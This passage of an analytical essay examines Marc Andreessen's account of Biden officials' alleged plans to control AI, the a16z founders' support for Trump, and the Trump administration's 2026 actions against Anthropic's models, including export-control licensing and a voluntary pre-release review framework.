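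Even so, "entire areas of physics" is an exaggeration, whether it was the official's or Andreessen's, because the Act never covered all of nuclear physics. Universities kept teaching the subject, and physicists kept publishing about the structure of the atomic nucleus. In the 1950s the government released a large amount of reactor research to encourage civilian nuclear power. The information that stayed secret was mostly about engineering, such as bomb design and some methods of enriching uranium, but it also included a few areas of research close to weapons.

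The mathematics of AI would be much harder to hide. Neural networks rely on calculus and linear algebra, which undergraduates all over the world learn, and researchers had published the main methods for training language models long before 2024. During the war the government also employed most of the physicists working on the bomb and owned the factories, whereas private companies develop AI. Sullivan made this contrast in October 2024, when he told an audience at the National Defense University that the government had shaped nuclear physics from early on but had not led the recent progress in AI.

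The legal obstacles are just as large. A president can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Congress went further for nuclear technology in the Atomic Energy Act, but no similar law exists for AI. The government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but this would not apply to a researcher who posts a paper online instead.

Courts might also have objected. The closest precedent is cryptography, a branch of mathematics that the government tried to control in the 1990s by restricting exports of encryption software. The Open Source Initiative letter cites a federal appeals court's 2000 ruling that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. People cannot read model weights as they read source code, so a court might treat the two differently.

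In the June 2024 interview, Buchanan told Washington AI Network that the government had no authority to make companies publish information about their training data, require watermarks on AI-generated content, or impose stricter security on AI systems. If the administration lacked even these powers, it could hardly have closed the industry to new companies without help from Congress, and Buchanan acknowledged that AI bills were making little progress there.

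The government could plausibly have kept only narrower things secret, such as the weights of a particular model or the techniques a company used to train it, especially if the company was working for the military. An official who said "we can do that" was therefore overstating the government's power. The remark would still have been alarming, because the two investors could not know how seriously the official meant it.

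### A plan, a forecast or an embellishment

The case that officials announced a plan rests mainly on the word of Andreessen and Horowitz. Both were at the meeting, they agree about the remark on physics, and Buchanan did not contradict them when he had the chance. The Commerce Department had also discussed controls on models. But no draft law, memo or second official has emerged to support the story, and such a plan would have required powers that the White House did not have. Revealing it to two wealthy critics who owned a popular podcast would also have been reckless.

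The evidence fits better with officials forecasting that AI would become concentrated, or mentioning what the government might do in an emergency. Buchanan said openly that he expected scaling to favour big companies. Sullivan had been preparing for extreme outcomes for years. In 2022 he organised an exercise in the Situation Room, the White House's crisis centre, on how an AI arms race with China might develop, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. In his October 2024 speech he said he had to make sure the government was ready for every scenario.

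After he left office, Sullivan said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that AI was too uncertain for the government to dictate much yet, and that the government should prepare rules it could use if necessary. He also listed the concentration of wealth and power among the risks of AI. He may have been trying to make his record look better in hindsight, but these remarks match what he said in office. People who plan for emergencies discuss drastic measures that they hope never to use. If one such official told Andreessen what the government could do, and another told him that only a few companies would matter, he might well have combined the two remarks and taken them as a threat.

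Andreessen probably also embellished the account somewhat, since it became more definite as he retold it, though people often do this without noticing. He is unlikely to have invented all of it, because parts were already in the July 2024 podcast.

Both men had reasons to tell the story in its strongest form. Their firm had invested in the AI companies xAI, Mistral and Character.AI, as TechCrunch noted, and stood to gain from lighter regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that the firm has since regularly been the first outside call senior White House officials make when considering moves that affect AI companies. The story helps to justify the firm's alliance with Trump. Horowitz shares these interests, so his support does not independently confirm Andreessen's account.

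The former officials also have interests. Buchanan and Sullivan were defending their own work. Sullivan told Axios he hoped to work on AI in the private sector, although he then took a post at Harvard. Klein introduced Buchanan in March 2025 as someone with no connection to an AI lab.

Some of the officials' colleagues did join an AI company. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, now leads national security policy at Anthropic, which also hired others who helped shape federal AI policy (Fox News, 2026). In March 2026, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, connected these hires with Andreessen's story (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). The jobs are a reason to be careful with anything Chhabra or the others might now say about the meetings, but they are poor evidence of a plan in 2024. Companies often hire former officials for their contacts and knowledge, and Anthropic has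 also recruited Republican staff and put a former Trump aide, Chris Liddell, on its board.

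## Did the claims move technology leaders to Trump, and what did he then do?

Trump had taken a16z's side on AI before Andreessen and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024, so they may have encouraged him but did not give him the idea. He promised in December 2023 to cancel Executive Order 14110, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise. The two investors had dinner with him at Bedminster, his golf club in New Jersey. Fortune (2024) reported that when they endorsed him on their podcast on 16 July, Horowitz read out the platform's promise, said it "sounds like a good plan to me" and mentioned that they had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner.

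### From the endorsement to the election

Andreessen and Horowitz gave money within days of Kamala Harris replacing Biden as the Democratic candidate. According to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024), each gave $2.5 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate. Their donations made up 18% of the $27.8 million the group raised that quarter. Andreessen gave another $844,600 to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party, which brought his known total to about $3.3 million by mid-October.

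Horowitz partly changed course on 4 October, when he told his staff by email that he and his wife would make a "significant donation" to groups supporting Harris. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) published the email in full. Horowitz explained that Harris had been a friend for more than ten years and that his talks with her team had encouraged him. The firm kept its position because she had not yet stated a technology policy. Bloomberg found no record of the gift in mid-October, but the filings then available ran only to the end of September, so they could not show whether he had made it.

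Horowitz had no reason to flatter Trump in the email, but he still called the Biden administration "exceptionally destructive on tech policy", especially on cryptocurrency and AI. His complaint about AI was therefore probably sincere. But he did not mention the May meetings. If officials had told him that start-ups would not be allowed to exist, it is odd that he was willing to help elect that administration's vice president before she had said what she would do differently. He may have been willing out of friendship, or because he thought she would drop the plan.

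Few voters can have chosen Trump because of the story about two or three companies, because Andreessen first told it publicly three weeks after the election. Before then, people who followed the endorsement could hear the milder version. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) quoted Andreessen's fear that "we could have linear algebra being declared a state secret". That may have worried some engineers, but it was a small part of a 90-minute podcast about start-up policy.

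Influence on other donors is harder to rule out, because the founders could have told them the full story privately, but the public evidence points to other motives. The day after the endorsement, the investor David Sacks posted a list of 17 technology and business figures who backed Trump, which Fortune reproduced. At least four of them, the twins Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss and the investors Kyle Samani and Tushar Jain, had made their careers in cryptocurrency. Peter Thiel had supported Trump in 2016. Elon Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July, just after a gunman tried to kill Trump and three days before the a16z podcast. Fast Company's *How Biden’s AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* treated AI as a cause, but noted that talk of a rightward shift in the industry seemed to rest on recent pledges from a few people such as Andreessen, Musk and Joe Lonsdale.

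Many others in the industry supported Harris. According to Fortune (2024), Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, told venture capitalists on a fundraising call for Harris that people who worried about "little corner cases in crypto, taxation, or regulation" were overlooking the value of stability. Reed Hastings of Netflix gave $6.9 million to a group supporting her, more than the $5.8 million that Andreessen and Horowitz are known to have given for Trump by that point. These individual gifts cannot show how the whole industry divided, but they do show that a16z did not represent all of it.

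### AI and the other motives

Fortune counted taxes, AI and cryptocurrency as the three main arguments in the endorsement. Biden had proposed a minimum tax on the very rich that would have counted gains on shares they had not sold. A start-up founder can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper but have little cash to pay such a tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission under Gensler was suing cryptocurrency companies for selling what it considered unregistered securities, and a16z had invested heavily in such companies. The firm's founders also objected in their manifesto that the government was stopping large companies from buying start-ups. Such sales are one of the main ways venture capitalists get their money back.

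The firm's spending suggests that cryptocurrency mattered more to it than AI in 2024. *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reports that by the time of the endorsement, the firm had given $44 million to Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. That is more than seven times the two founders' known gifts for Trump. The spending is imperfect evidence of the firm's priorities, because the AI industry had no equivalent of Fairshake to support that year.

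Critics disagreed about how much of the firm's case was sincere. In the discussion *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump* (Hendrix, 2024), the media scholar Dave Karpf argued that Andreessen and Horowitz were angry because the administration had not helped cryptocurrency succeed, and that their talk of the future was a cover. The political scientist Henry Farrell agreed that a lot of money was at stake but thought they believed what they said. In his view, they regard entrepreneurs as the heroes of human progress, and they sounded hurt that some senior officials would not meet them.

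Farrell's reading fits the evidence better. The firm had been arguing against AI regulation since 2023, and it kept spending on the issue after its side won. But taxes and cryptocurrency gave the founders strong reasons to support Trump anyway, so the May meetings probably confirmed a choice they were already close to making.

### The firm's influence from 2025

Andreessen said he spent "maybe half" of his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, in the weeks after the election. *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump* (Pringle, 2024) reports that he was advising on technology and economic policy and helping to choose officials, though he denied being at the centre of every decision. He said this in the same interview with Weiss in which he repeated his account of the May meetings, so he was describing the Biden administration's alleged plan for AI while helping to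 choose officials for the Trump administration.

Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z investor, joined that government as a senior White House adviser. He and Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, produced the AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The firm's theory of regulatory capture also became common in the administration. Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors, and Sacks accused them of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer. Sacks and Vance had both been venture capitalists and may well have reached this view without Andreessen's help.

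The firm wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025, but the Senate rejected it after members of both parties objected. The firm then backed Leading the Future, a super PAC modelled on Fairshake that supports candidates friendly to AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). That is over four times what they are known to have given for Trump in 2024, which suggests AI had become a higher priority. Together they also gave $6 million to Trump's own super PAC in 2025, The Independent reported. By February 2026 a16z managed $90 billion and was pressing for a federal AI standard that would override state laws, according to Emily Birnbaum and Oma Seddiq of Bloomberg.

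### The claims return in the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its models, and Anthropic refused to amend its contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday evening to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon threatened either to drop Anthropic and declare it a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company tailor its model to the military's needs. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) confirmed the Defense Production Act threat from its own sources.

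Biden had used the same law only to ask companies for information. Hegseth was threatening to use it to force a private company to change what its product would do. This is very close to Andreessen's warning to Rogan that chief executives would have to do whatever a cabinet secretary told them. But the dispute was about one supplier's terms for one customer, not about who may build AI.

Trump and Hegseth chose the other option. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the administration then defended the supply-chain label in court. Two days after the order, Sacks replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen telling Weiss about the May meetings, and said Biden's AI staff had gone to work at Anthropic. The post had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that endorsed it.

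Sacks offered no new evidence about the meetings. He used the story to present Anthropic as continuing a plan for government control of AI, at a time when the company was resisting the government's demands. Many more people may have heard the story through this post, as an argument against Anthropic, than through the original podcasts.

### The federal restrictions of 2026

The administration's view of AI risk changed that spring because of Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic had given a preview to about 50 companies, and the White House opposed its plan to add 70 more. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine their models before release. The former AI Safety Institute would do this work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had renamed the institute in June 2025, while complaining that "censorship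 and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after Sacks and other technology leaders called him. On 2 June he signed a version that Mitchell (2026) describes as narrower in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The scheme is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

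Ten days later the administration imposed a licence requirement by another route. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5, however, had extra safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

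Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set by law.

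Lutnick relied on export-control law, not the Defense Production Act. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation.

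This legal basis had obvious weaknesses. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Export law also applies when someone "releases" technology to a foreigner, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. The department itself had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government could respond that a foreign laboratory might train its own model on Fable 5's replies. The article doubts that the possibility of copying a model is enough, because the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can laboriously work out its source code. Lawfare, however, found the legal framework "facially plausible", unlike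 the supply-chain label.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence for Mythos 5. On the same day OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days, but the department reserved the right to bring them back, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

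That left the voluntary framework from the June order. Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

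| | Biden's reporting requirement | Trump's voluntary framework | Trump's letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those above the compute thresholds | Those whose models the NSA director designates | Anthropic |
| Compulsory | Yes | No | Yes |
| What it involved | Reporting on training, security and test results | Government access for up to 30 days before release to partners | A licence before any foreign person could use the models |
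| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Executive order, with companies' consent | Export-control law |
| Outcome | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Officials had an unpublished draft in August 2026 | Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days |

### The charge of inconsistency

Techdirt editor Mike Masnick has accused the two investors of inconsistency, because they said they backed Trump to protect AI from government control and his administration then took control of it. Dean Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan in Trump's White House, has described the new arrangement as de facto licensing. Developers don't legally need permission, but they have seen officials take a rival's product off the market in an evening, so they will find it hard to refuse a request to delay a release. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 fits this description, although the company called the delay a "short-term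 step" and had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

The June letter was far worse than Executive Order 14110 by a16z's own arguments. The firm had objected to regulating models instead of their harmful uses, and to rules that might later become licensing requirements. Lutnick regulated two models directly, by licence and without warning. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the controls, arguing that export rules work only for goods that pass through physical chokepoints.

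Trump's restrictions on developers were stricter than those Biden actually imposed, and they immediately hurt start-ups that had built products on Fable 5, as Legion's lawsuit shows. A defender of Trump's policy could answer that his officials were reacting to a specific model with known hacking abilities, and that they lifted the controls within three weeks. Andreessen had described a permanent arrangement that would keep start-ups out of the industry, whereas nothing in the June letter stopped anyone from building a competitor to Fable 5. This distinction is fair only if one accepts Andreessen's account of Biden's plan.

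Andreessen and Sacks both now sit on Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, so they can object privately. a16z has also publicly opposed at least one restriction the administration was considering. In July 2026 officials were looking at ways to limit Americans' access to powerful Chinese open-weight models, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one called Kimi K3. The firm joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others in signing *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter with 25 signatories. According to The State of AI's summary, the signatories conceded that nobody can take back published weights, but argued that relying on a few closed models creates large single points of failure and that open models spread competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

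Casado had argued much the same in 2023, so the firm has been consistent on open models under both presidents. Its financial interest is also clearest on this issue. The letter did not cover the kind of power Lutnick had used in June, which works only on closed models that a developer can switch off.

Trump's officials made a leading company withdraw two models within hours, even though they had no clear authority to dictate who could use an AI model. Biden's officials also lacked clear authority, which makes it less likely that they announced a plan to control access, but the withdrawal weakens this argument against Andreessen's story. If someone in the White House did boast in May 2024 about what the government could do to AI companies, the boast was more realistic than it seemed at the time.
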